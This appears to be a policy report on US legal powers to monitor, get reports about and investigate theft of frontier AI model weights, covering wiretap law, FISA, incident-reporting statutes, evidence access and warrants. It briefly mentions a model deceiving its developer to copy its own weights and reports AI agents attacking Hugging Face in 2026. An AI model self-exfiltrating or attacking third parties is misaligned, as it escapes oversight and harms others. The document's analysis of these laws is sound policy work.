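An official may intercept a communication if one party has agreed beforehand, even if the other doesn't know. Some states, including California, require everyone's consent. In August 2009 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that such laws could not block EINSTEIN, because federal law overrides state laws that obstruct its purposes. That conclusion concerned federal systems, but the Office also cited a ruling that federal officers in a federal investigation need not follow a stricter state wiretap law. FBI agents in a Californian data centre would probably rely on that ruling.

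#### A computer trespasser

Congress added the third exception in 2001, in the USA PATRIOT Act. It lets the owner of a computer invite officials to watch someone who has broken into it, without a court order. The Office of Legal Counsel sets out four conditions:

1. The owner or operator of the computer authorises officials to intercept the trespasser's communications on it.
2. The official is lawfully engaged in an investigation.
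3. The official has reasonable grounds to believe that the contents of those communications will be relevant to the investigation.
4. The interception does not acquire anyone else's communications.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The Office doubted that EINSTEIN could meet it, because the sensors might also store messages from people who were not trespassers. In a weight theft, agents could try to meet it by recording only the traffic between one compromised server and the intruder's address. They could not use this exception to copy all outgoing traffic and sort it afterwards.

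The definition of a trespasser is also narrow. It covers someone who uses the computer without authorisation, but excludes anyone whom the owner knows to have a contract for access to "all or part" of it. A bribed engineer is therefore not a trespasser. Read literally, the exclusion also covers a paying customer who breaks out of the ordinary service and into the server that holds the weights, at least if the contract gives access to part of the same computer.

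At the start of an incident, officials may not know whether the thief is an insider or an outsider. An engineer who sends out the weights using his own password produces much the same traffic as a foreign spy who has stolen that password, but the exception covers only the spy. A careful agency would therefore also get the consent of a party, so that its authority to monitor does not depend on guessing who the thief is.

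### The separate rules for addressing data

The Wiretap Act protects the contents of communications, while a separate statute covers addressing data. Under that statute, officials normally need a court order to use a pen register, which records where outgoing communications go, or a trap-and-trace device, which records where incoming ones come from. The order is fairly easy to get because a government lawyer only has to certify that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. In certain emergencies, including an ongoing criminal attack on a computer, a senior Justice Department official can approve the recording at once and seek the order within 48 hours.

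No order is needed if the user consents, or if a provider records the data to protect its property or its users from abuse. The Office of Legal Counsel noted that this provider exception is broader than the one in the Wiretap Act, because the recording does not have to be "necessary". But the statute has no exception for trespassers, so agents who rely on the trespasser rule to record contents would still need another legal basis to record the addresses.

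Addressing data may be most of what the government needs. EINSTEIN 1.0, the earlier version of the system, recorded only each packet's source, destination, size, protocol and time. A one-terabyte file fills about 670 million packets of the usual maximum size, 1,500 bytes. A program that adds up packet sizes by destination would show the total growing without reading the packets' contents. EINSTEIN 1.0 analysed traffic after the event, which would have been too slow, but a modern network can produce such totals within minutes.

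These totals cannot show whether the terabyte contains weights or an ordinary backup. Reading the packets may not settle this either, because a competent thief encrypts the file first. The developer can often find out faster from its own logs, which record the program that opened the weights and the account it ran under. So the government loses less than one might expect by giving up the power to read contents.

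### What the NSA may collect abroad

The NSA's general authority to collect foreign communications comes from Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. When the agency watches a foreigner's server from outside the United States, it usually needs neither a court order nor anyone's consent. In the California example, it could therefore lawfully see the weights arrive on a server abroad, even though it would have no authority to monitor the developer's network as they were being copied out.

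FISA applies inside the United States. Its closest definition of electronic surveillance covers officials who acquire, inside the country, the contents of a wire communication to or from a person in the country without any party's consent. They generally need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, to do this. They must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which an ordinary American developer is not. The definition excludes communications that officials intercept with a party's consent or under the trespasser exception. The Office of Legal Counsel read FISA's consent rule the same way as the Wiretap Act's, so an agency with valid consent under one normally has it under the other.

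### Section 702 and its lapse

Section 702 of FISA, enacted in 2008, allowed collection inside the United States without an individual court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted procedures to the surveillance court, which could approve them for up to a year at a time. Officials could then direct American communications companies to hand over the messages of chosen foreigners abroad. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), on the privacy site anoni.net, the government estimated that it had 349,823 such targets in 2025.

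The NSA may not use section 702 to target an American developer, or anyone in the United States. It may target a foreign hacker's email account, which could give warning of a planned theft. It might also be able to intercept stolen data in transit to the hacker. In June 2015, *The New York Times* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the Justice Department had allowed the NSA to search internet cables in the United States for addresses and malicious code linked to foreign governments. Weights sent to such an address might therefore pass a point where the NSA already collects traffic. But the agency would have to know the address in advance, and collecting one foreign target's traffic does not entitle it to monitor everything that leaves a developer's network.

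Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, together with the rest of its title of FISA, but collection has continued under a transition rule. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, existing orders and directives remain in force until their own expiry dates, and lawmakers have said that the court approved another year of collection in March. The order remained unpublished, but the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027.

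Companies still have to comply with directives issued before the lapse. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that some lawmakers were concerned that companies would challenge the directives in court and stop supplying information in the meantime. There is little sign of this so far. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

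Congress has not agreed on a renewal. The House passed one in April by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 in June against taking it up. The main dispute is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected material for Americans' communications. The administration wants a renewal before January, when Democrats take control of Congress. They would probably demand stricter limits, as Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) explains. In mid-November, Congress had still not decided whether to include a renewal in the annual defence bill.

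If Congress does nothing, officials will generally need an individual order for each foreign target whose messages they want to collect inside the United States. The evidence for an order may be easy to assemble when the target is a known foreign intelligence officer, but it is harder when the target is a relay server that somebody recently rented under a false name. The NSA's collection abroad would continue as before, and a developer could still consent to monitoring of its own network.

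### Why the FBI or CISA would normally act

The NSA defends the government's classified and military networks but has no general authority to monitor private US networks. Executive Order 12333 lets it lend equipment, expertise and staff to other agencies, so an NSA specialist might well help with a case at a developer. But another agency would normally lead the case and would have to supply the legal authority.

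For an active theft, that agency would usually be the FBI, which investigates both computer crime and foreign spying in the United States. Its agents can therefore readily meet the trespasser exception's requirement of a lawful investigation, and they can seek a court order if consent is incomplete. CISA does not conduct criminal investigations, so it is better placed to examine a network with the owner's permission than to record a trespasser's messages.

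### Whose consent counts?

A developer can let officials examine its own machines and can consent to the interception of messages addressed to it. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that when someone fills in a form on an agency's website, the agency is a party to the communication and may agree to its interception. A customer's prompt looks similar, because the customer sends it to the developer's service and gets an answer back. If a court accepted the comparison, the developer's consent would be enough under the Wiretap Act for much of the traffic on its link, even if customers had not agreed.

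The comparison is weaker when the developer only carries a message between other people, as when a model forwards an email for a customer. The constitutional question is also less settled than in 2009, when the Office relied on a long-standing rule that people who tell someone a secret take the risk that the other person will pass it to the government. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that customers can reasonably expect privacy in emails stored with their internet provider, even though the provider can read them. People often tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a lawyer, and a judge might well extend the same protection to those conversations.

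The Office stated that an agency cannot consent on its employees' behalf to the interception of their messages, even on a network that the agency owns. Either the employee or the person at the other end must consent. An employer has more freedom to consent when officials want to search a computer. In *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), the federal appeals court covering California held that a company could consent to a search of the computer in an employee's office.

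The cloud company owns the building, the machines and often the link, so officials need its permission to install anything. As the owner of the computers, it could probably also authorise officials to monitor a trespasser. But it is not a party to its tenants' communications, and owning the cable does not let it consent for them. Several tenants, including rival AI companies, may share the same link. The developer operates the servers it rents but cannot authorise anyone to install equipment in another company's building. Officials would want written permission from both the cloud company and the developer.

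### Banners and contract terms

Federal agencies obtained their employees' consent through a log-on banner. Its model text stated that users had "no reasonable expectation of privacy" on the system, and that the government could monitor and search anything on it for any lawful purpose and disclose what it found. Users had to click "I agree". An agency could use a signed agreement instead, but it had to certify to Homeland Security that it had obtained clear consent before the sensors scanned its traffic. In another opinion, the Justice Department (2009) concluded that the same click was also enough to comply with the Communications Act's separate ban on disclosing messages.

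A developer could use a similar banner for its own staff. It would need to mention the government, because an employee who accepts that "the company monitors its devices" has not clearly agreed to monitoring by the FBI. Managers would also have to act consistently with the banner. The Office of Legal Counsel cited a case in which a police officer's superiors told him informally that nobody would read the messages on his work pager, although a written policy allowed them to be read. An appeals court found that he could expect privacy. The Supreme Court reversed in 2010 because it considered the search reasonable, but it left open whether his expectation was justified.

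Contract terms are a less reliable source of consent from customers. A privacy policy may allow the developer to disclose information when the law requires it or to stop abuse, but a court might not read permission for occasional disclosures as consent to a government sensor that runs all day. Courts accept implied consent, but they look for signs that the person knew about the monitoring and carried on anyway. Someone using a bank's chatbot may not know which developer supplies the model.

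The developer could use its terms of service to get customers' consent to the sensor, but that might drive customers away, especially foreign ones. It would also be hard to reconcile with any contract that promises a business customer not to keep its prompts. The developer would do better to rely on its own consent wherever it is a party to the communication, and to keep the sensor off all other communications.

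### EINSTEIN and the defence contractors

EINSTEIN 2.0 checked a copy of federal traffic for signatures, patterns that identify known malicious code, without disturbing the original traffic. When traffic matched a signature, the sensor sent an alert with the addresses and the time. It also kept the matching packets, which could include whole emails, for analysts to read.

According to Benton's *DHS Network Monitoring*, the Congressional Research Service warned that the programme could amount to an unreasonable search, though it thought the government had strong arguments. Those arguments would be weaker at a private developer, whose staff are not federal employees and whose customers are not writing to the government. The method would also be poorly suited to detecting weight theft. In 2020, EINSTEIN failed to detect Russian intruders who had entered federal agencies through a corrupted update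 to SolarWinds software, because no signature for the attack existed yet. A thief who sends encrypted weights to a new server would not match a list of known malicious code either.

The Pentagon tried a different arrangement in 2011 to protect defence contractors. The NSA gave threat signatures, some of them classified, to the contractors' internet providers. The providers used them to screen the traffic of contractors that had volunteered, blocking infected emails and connections to known malicious sites. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, said the government would not itself monitor, intercept or store the companies' communications. Homeland Security took over the programme in 2012, and Executive Order 13636 extended it to critical infrastructure in 2013. In a separate voluntary programme, the Pentagon gave contractors threat information to use on their own networks.

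This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with the Wiretap Act, because a private company handles the traffic with its customer's permission. It also helps keep signatures secret, since the government can show them to a few cleared people at the provider rather than to every contractor. It does not entirely settle whether the provider is acting as the government's agent, because the government chooses what the provider looks for. It was also less useful than officials had hoped. *The Washington Post* reported in January 2012 that a Carnegie Mellon University review had found that the pilot detected few threats the companies could not have caught with their own information.

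The contractors' arrangement might work better against weight theft, because the most useful secret could be just the address of a foreign server. A cloud company with cleared staff could hold a list of such addresses and compare it with the traffic leaving a developer's servers. If it found a match, it could call the developer within minutes without having to send anybody's messages to the NSA.

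### A sensor on the link out of the data centre

In the California example, a federal agency with the right permissions may place a sensor on the link. What the agency may record depends mostly on who operates the sensor and whose traffic passes it.

| Arrangement | What it may record | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer operates the sensor and adds addresses from the government | Addresses, volumes, and contents as far as it needs them to protect its weights | Officials must not take over the search |
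| The FBI records addressing data | Sources, destinations, times and volumes | It needs a court order or users' consent, or an emergency approval followed by an order |
| The FBI records one intruder | Contents of that intruder's communications | All four trespasser conditions must hold, and an insider does not qualify |
| An agency copies and scans all traffic | Contents, but only where a party has consented or another exception applies | Other tenants and some customers may not have consented |
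| The NSA operates its own permanent sensor | Nothing on the strength of its foreign mission alone | Another agency should lead, with NSA help |

The first arrangement is the easiest to defend and would probably be enough. Once the developer knows the foreign server's address, an engineer can tell the FBI how much data has gone there, and when, without inspecting the contents of any packet or disclosing customers' prompts.

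The FBI may still want its own recording to use as evidence or to learn how the intruder works. Its sensor should sit on the developer's own connection, before the traffic joins that of other tenants, and record only the intruder's communications. The developer and the owner of the building can sign their permissions in advance, so that the developer only has to name the affected server when an incident begins. But ten minutes is hardly enough to install new equipment on the fastest line, so the developer would have to connect the sensor beforehand and leave it off until an authorised employee turns it on.

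## What must a developer tell the state, and what may the state do with it?

A sensor on the developer's connection helps only if somebody decides to switch it on. The developer will often be the first to discover a theft and may prefer to keep quiet. A legal duty to report would take that choice away. Several laws require companies to report security incidents, but the two American laws written for frontier developers do not require them to report a theft of weights that has not yet injured anyone.

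### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their exfiltration, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a spy copies the weights and only studies them, nobody is injured and the developer does not have to report the theft.

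SB 53 also requires a developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. This duty applies only to a "critical safety incident". Read literally, that means a theft must already have injured someone before the 24-hour deadline applies. A court might read the law more broadly, since a warning of imminent danger is of little use after the harm has happened.

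Another part of the definition does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might therefore have to report that a model used deception to copy its own weights, but not that a foreign intelligence service copied them.

The injury condition is also hard to apply when the injury happens long after the theft. Suppose the thief uses the copy six months later to attack a hospital, and a patient dies. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, and the developer has 15 days from discovering this to report it. But the stolen copy runs on the thief's machines and sends the developer no logs, so the developer may never learn of the connection.

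New York nearly took a different approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An early draft on the New York State Senate's website made theft of weights reportable even if nobody had been hurt, provided it gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes much the same reporting test. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's, as the law firm Davis Polk (2026) explains. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's injury condition word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

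New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and the period can start earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that it runs either from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot delay its report by prolonging its investigation. The report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers.

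That office may add reporting requirements by rule. It could try to require reports of thefts that have injured nobody, though a developer might object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also give the office the names and contact details of three people who answer official inquiries. The NSA officers in the California example needed such a list, though the Act does not require any of the three to be reachable at night.

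Neither California nor New York can easily tell when a developer has failed to make a required report. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on press reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. The maximum penalty for a large developer is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bad publicity may well deter a company with billions in revenue more than these fines do.

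SB 53 does give the authorities two indirect ways to learn of a silent theft. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a developer that promised in its framework to report every theft of weights would risk a penalty if it didn't. The law also protects certain employees who tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Because the definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's "storage" of a model, stolen weights that could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify. The whistleblower chapter defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include thefts that damage property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but does not add to what the company must report. Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

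California's Office of Emergency Services may send a developer's report to the federal government but does not have to, and it must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. The developer would have to call the FBI directly for it to hear of a theft quickly.

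### Europe's five-day deadline

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that the Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it applies to American companies too. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, for example to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights or property, so a theft that has harmed nobody does not clearly qualify.

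The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they become aware of their model's involvement. It names the exfiltration of weights as an example, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the Code's deadlines for other harms as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Until an incident is resolved, the developer must send the AI Office an update at least every four weeks.

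Developers can choose whether to sign the Code. Those that do not must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A signatory might therefore argue that a brief intrusion was not serious, but it would struggle to argue this about the theft of a complete copy of its best model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information and access to models, so it can check what a developer has told it.

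### Federal rules

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened. CISA must pass the report to other relevant agencies within 24 hours. But the companies' duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later postponed the final version to May 2026. After Hochul signed the amendments to the RAISE Act in March 2026, Davis Polk found no federal incident-reporting standard that developers could use in place of the Act's.

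CISA's proposal would suit weight theft well. It would require companies to report a "substantial loss of confidentiality" in their systems, even if it caused no injury. It also covers unauthorised access through a cloud or data-hosting company, which is one way to reach a developer's rented servers. A large AI developer would probably have to report, because the proposal applies to companies above small-business size in any critical infrastructure sector, and information technology is one of those sectors.

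The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 rule requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. They must make this decision without unreasonable delay. The theft of a flagship model would almost certainly be material for a company that sells little else. It is less clear for Alphabet, Google's parent, which earns most of its money from advertising. The rule does not apply to private developers.

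The thief can also read what a company discloses to investors, although the company is allowed to leave out technical details that would hamper its response. If publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the Attorney General can delay it for up to 30 days, then for up to another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases for up to 60 more, for a maximum of 120 days. Companies normally request the delay through the FBI, so a listed developer that wants to keep a theft out of the news has a good reason to tell the FBI at once.

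Pentagon contractors have a separate duty to report within 72 hours any incident that affects certain controlled defence information or a system that holds it. They must then preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case the Pentagon asks for them. A commercial model's weights are not usually controlled defence information, so these rules would apply mainly to a developer that kept its weights on the same system as such information.

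Under these rules, the duty to report a complete, silent theft that has harmed nobody would be as follows.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it cover the silent theft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | No, unless the office extends the duty by rule |
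| EU Code of Practice | AI Office | 5 days from awareness | Yes, for developers that signed |
| CIRCIA | CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Probably, once a final rule is in force |
| Securities rule | The public | 4 business days from finding it material | Yes, if the company is listed and the theft is material |

Until a CIRCIA rule is in force, a private American developer that has not signed the EU Code could therefore have no clear duty under any of them to tell a government that its weights were stolen.

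### The delays of 2026

Every deadline in the table starts when the company discovers, believes or decides something, so none limits the time before that. Two incidents in 2026, neither of them a theft of weights, show how long it can take for the right people to find out.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, according to a technical report it published the following month. A 15-day reporting deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 4 August, and a five-day deadline on 25 July. The attackers were running on OpenAI's own systems, an advantage few companies have when investigating an attack, yet OpenAI still took nine days from the start of the attack to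 identify them.

The delay in Australia was far longer. Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June, and the government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened the time between discovery and disclosure, but not any time before somebody noticed the access.

A report filed on time will usually arrive too late to stop the copying. At 100 megabits per second, the example model can be copied in 22 hours, while the strictest deadline in either state law is 24 hours. A report still gives officials a chance to look for the copy, warn other developers who use the same vulnerable software, and prepare for misuse, if they can decide quickly enough what to do. These steps are more useful on the first day than on the fifteenth, when the thief has probably made duplicates. The long deadlines are therefore better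 suited to learning from incidents than to containing them.

### What investigators need, and what comes with it

Officials can learn from a report that something has happened, but investigators need evidence from the developer's systems to find out who took the weights and how. Most of that evidence also contains other people's information.

Logs are the most useful information a developer can give the state. They record which accounts opened the weights, which programs those accounts ran, and which addresses the servers connected to. But they may also contain customers' prompts and the names of employees who did nothing wrong.

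A disk image is an exact copy of everything on a disk, including many deleted files. Investigators want one because an intruder may have altered the logs, but traces of malicious software often remain elsewhere on the disk. An image of an engineer's laptop will probably include private messages and unreleased research. An image of the server that stores the model includes the weights, so an investigator who takes the image away has another copy of what was stolen. A copy of the working memory of a machine running the model may also contain the weights.

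Investigators can usually copy the disk that holds the operating system and leave out the storage that holds the weights. To recognise the stolen file later, they can use a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file and, in practice, unique to it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. But changing a single number in the file produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes would not identify a model that the thief had compressed or trained further. The developer would then have to examine the suspected copy.

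Account records show who registered an account, how they paid and when they logged in. They matter most when the thief started as a customer or used an employee's stolen password. If investigators suspect an insider, they may also want building access records and personnel files. They may also want connection records from the data centre's owner.

### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main American law on messages and customer records that a company already holds. It bars companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' messages to anyone, or other customer records to the government, unless an exception applies. Live interception has its own rules on whose consent counts.

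Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed, and how far it protects conversations with them is unsettled. A chatbot service fits fairly well into the category of "remote computing service", which covers companies that store or process data for the public. But the Act protects the contents held by such a service only if the provider lacks permission to use them for purposes other than storage and processing. Customers' conversations may therefore fall outside this protection if the developer's terms let it train new models on them. Developers would still be wise to assume that the Act applies, because customers can sue over an unlawful disclosure.

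After a theft, the most useful exception lets a provider disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. A developer could probably use it to give the FBI the records and prompts of an account the thief used, but could hardly justify handing over thousands of other customers' conversations just because they were on the same disk.

Another exception lets a provider disclose information when it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The theft of a commercial secret would not meet this test, but the theft of a model that could help with a biological weapon might, especially if the thief seemed about to use it.

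Much of what investigators need falls outside the Act's ban on voluntary disclosure. A developer's record of its own servers' connections is not normally a customer record, and the ban does not cover an email system that a company runs only for its staff, because that is not a service to the public. The developer can also share the technical signs of an attack under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, as long as that law remains in force. A lawyer who has sorted the company's records into these groups in advance can approve most of a request quickly.

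If the developer refuses, officials can compel disclosure of customer data, with stricter requirements for more sensitive material:

- A subpoena is enough for basic account details, such as a customer's name, means of payment, login times and network addresses.
- For other records, officials need a court order. They must give specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation.
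- For contents they generally need a warrant based on probable cause. The Act's text allows less for some older messages, but prosecutors have normally sought warrants since the *Warshak* ruling on stored email.

Meanwhile, officials can send a preservation request without a judge's approval. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, which can be extended once for another 90. This can be decisive because many companies delete detailed logs after a few weeks. In a foreign spying case, the FBI can also demand a limited set of customer records through a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval either.

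### Terms for an access agreement

A developer that hands over evidence voluntarily can attach conditions, preferably ones it has negotiated before an incident.

The scope should name the systems, the period and the purpose. In the California example, it might cover the logs of the servers that held the weights for the 90 days before the alarm, to find out who copied the file and where it went. A scope of "all relevant records" would lead to arguments later. But intruders move between machines, so the agreement also needs to name an employee who can extend the scope within the hour.

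Minimisation means removing what investigators do not need. The developer can delete prompts from the logs and replace customers' names with random codes, leaving times, addresses and volumes. If one code turns out to matter, investigators can ask for the name behind it. Filtering takes time, so in an emergency the developer might let investigators read unfiltered logs on its premises and filter only what they take away.

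A federal agency can't easily promise to delete everything when the case closes, because the law forbids agencies to destroy official records without an approved schedule, and prosecutors must keep evidence that might help a defendant. It is easier to limit what the agency receives. As under the Pentagon's contract rule, the developer can preserve the disk images itself while investigators keep only their notes, the hashes and the evidence they need for court. The EU's AI Act has a simpler rule that its authorities must delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

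The developer will also want to stop regulators from using the material it hands over, because its logs may contain evidence that it broke its own published security framework, for which California could fine it. CIRCIA restricts regulators' use of what companies report under it, and the 2015 Act does the same for shared threat information, but neither clearly covers a whole disk image that a developer volunteers. The agreement should therefore bar the agency from passing the material to regulators. The agreement cannot stop a court or a congressional committee from demanding the material, but the agency can promise to warn the developer in time for it to object. Prosecutors are unlikely to promise to ignore evidence of a crime by the developer.

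The agreement should forbid officials from copying or running the weights. A developer may want this in writing, since the NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to all the models. The agreement should also cover any stolen copy that officials recover from the thief's server, because the state would then have the weights without having taken them from the developer. Officials could keep that copy sealed and offline as evidence and destroy it when the courts no longer need it.

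The developer needs an audit to check that the agency keeps its word. The agency would log every official who opens the material, and someone outside the investigation, such as the agency's inspector general, would review the log. The agency should also have to tell the developer within a day if intruders get into the system that holds the developer's data. Federal law makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, but it offers little protection against officials who quietly reuse them inside the government.

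Finally, the state's access should end on a fixed date, perhaps after 30 days, unless the developer renews it in writing. Without an end date, emergency access can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The developer should be free to withdraw its consent sooner, but it may not get back what officials have already copied, and officials may apply for a warrant for the rest.

### A compulsory incident regime

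These terms do not address a developer that keeps a theft secret. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a system that would make reporting and access compulsory.

Before releasing a frontier system, its provider would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, supported by test results, that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the provider would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate any emergency response. It could then demand documents, logs and some access to the model's inner workings to find the cause, and could order all relevant providers to improve their security.

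Ortega takes this design from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms, where operators must report near misses. In 2024, for example, an American nuclear operator notified the regulator because a secondary containment facility had been out of service for eight hours, although nothing indicated that a meltdown would occur. A silent theft of weights is much more like that containment failure than like the injuries that California and New York wait for before requiring a report.

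Ortega's proposal would require a provider to report the theft only if it invalidated something the provider had claimed. In Ortega's example, the provider admits that its system could help with a cyberattack but claims that its guardrails prevent this. Theft of the weights would invalidate that claim, because the thief could remove or bypass the guardrails. If the provider had claimed that the system was too weak to help, the claim would still be true after the theft and the provider would have nothing to report. The proposal also covers only publicly released systems, so it would miss the theft of a model still in testing, which may be the one a thief wants most.

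Ortega recognises that providers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, and suggests that the agency could review each case before release to check that it makes certain broad claims. If these had to include a claim that the weights are secure, any theft of a released model would become reportable.

An agency that compelled every leading developer to hand over logs, security plans and access to models would be a second target for the spies it was meant to help stop. Ortega sets no rules for how the agency should store or reuse what it receives. Intruders have breached American agencies before. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management announced that intruders had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In January 2024 intruders broke into a CISA system where chemical plants filed their security assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken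 any data, but warned the plants that the intruders might have had access to it.

This objection is strongest against giving the agency copies of the weights or detailed plans of a developer's defences. It is much weaker against the 24-hour notice, which need only include the name of the model, the time of the theft and the address the file was sent to. An agency investigating a theft also needs less access than Ortega proposes. In the worked example, the agency examines the model's internal calculations to learn how an attacker got past a filter. After a theft, it needs to know how somebody reached a file, and investigators can usually learn that from logs and disk images without access to the model. They could examine these on the developer's premises, under the terms described above.

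The reports would still be sensitive, because a collection of every developer's recent security failures would help the next intruder. The agency could reduce this danger by leaving flaws out of the written record until the developer has fixed them. Keeping the evidence with the developer is not always safer, because after a theft the intruder may still be inside its network, where he can read the investigators' findings and delete the logs.

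## Can US authorities act when the developer has not agreed?

The state can get most of the help a developer could give only if the developer cooperates, and it may not do so in time. Its managers may refuse to take a paid service offline for reasons that officials cannot disclose, or may believe that their own engineers can deal with the intruder better than the government can.

Without the developer's agreement, the government could access the developer's computers and change something there itself, order the developer to act, or turn to another business the developer depends on, such as its cloud or network provider. Each option needs its own legal power, and Congress wrote none of these powers with model weights in mind.

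### Search warrants

Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs federal search warrants. An agent swears to facts that show probable cause to believe that a particular place holds evidence of a crime, its proceeds, or property used to commit it. A magistrate judge, who hears only from the government, can then authorise agents to search the place and seize what the warrant describes.

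Police can get a warrant to search property even if its owner is not a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a search of a student newspaper that the police did not suspect of a crime. Stealing weights from a server is a crime under computer fraud and trade secret laws, so the FBI could obtain a warrant to search the developer's server even though the developer is the victim.

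Magistrates could previously approve few searches outside their own districts, which made it hard to search a computer whose location was unknown or thousands of computers across the country. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 lets a magistrate in any district connected with the crime approve a remote search if somebody has used technology to hide the computer's location, or if hackers have damaged computers in five or more districts. The amendment did not change the standard of proof for a warrant. Agents must make reasonable efforts to tell the owner about the search, though a court can let them delay doing so.

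The FBI wouldn't need this amendment to search the developer's servers in the California example. It knows where they are, so a magistrate in that district could sign an ordinary warrant. The amendment would be more useful if the thief sent the file through a hidden relay or through infected machines in several states.

Judges can approve a simple warrant quickly. In *Missouri v. McNeely* (2013), a drink-driving case, Chief Justice Roberts noted that some judges had signed and returned warrants by email in less than 15 minutes. But those warrants follow a standard form, whereas an agent who wants to alter a developer's server must explain which machine is involved, what the FBI will do to it and why that is lawful.

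Agents may act without a warrant in some emergencies, for example to save a life or to stop someone from destroying evidence. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so the FBI could rely on destruction of evidence only if the intruder was also erasing logs. Danger to life would be a stronger argument for some models, as it is when a developer discloses customer data in an emergency. Police may also secure a scene while they seek a warrant. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), the Supreme Court allowed officers to keep a man out of his home for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant. The FBI could argue that unplugging one cable is a similar measure, but no court appears to have considered this.

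### Exchange, the KV botnet and PlugX

The FBI has used warrants several times to remove hackers' code from private computers without asking the owners first.

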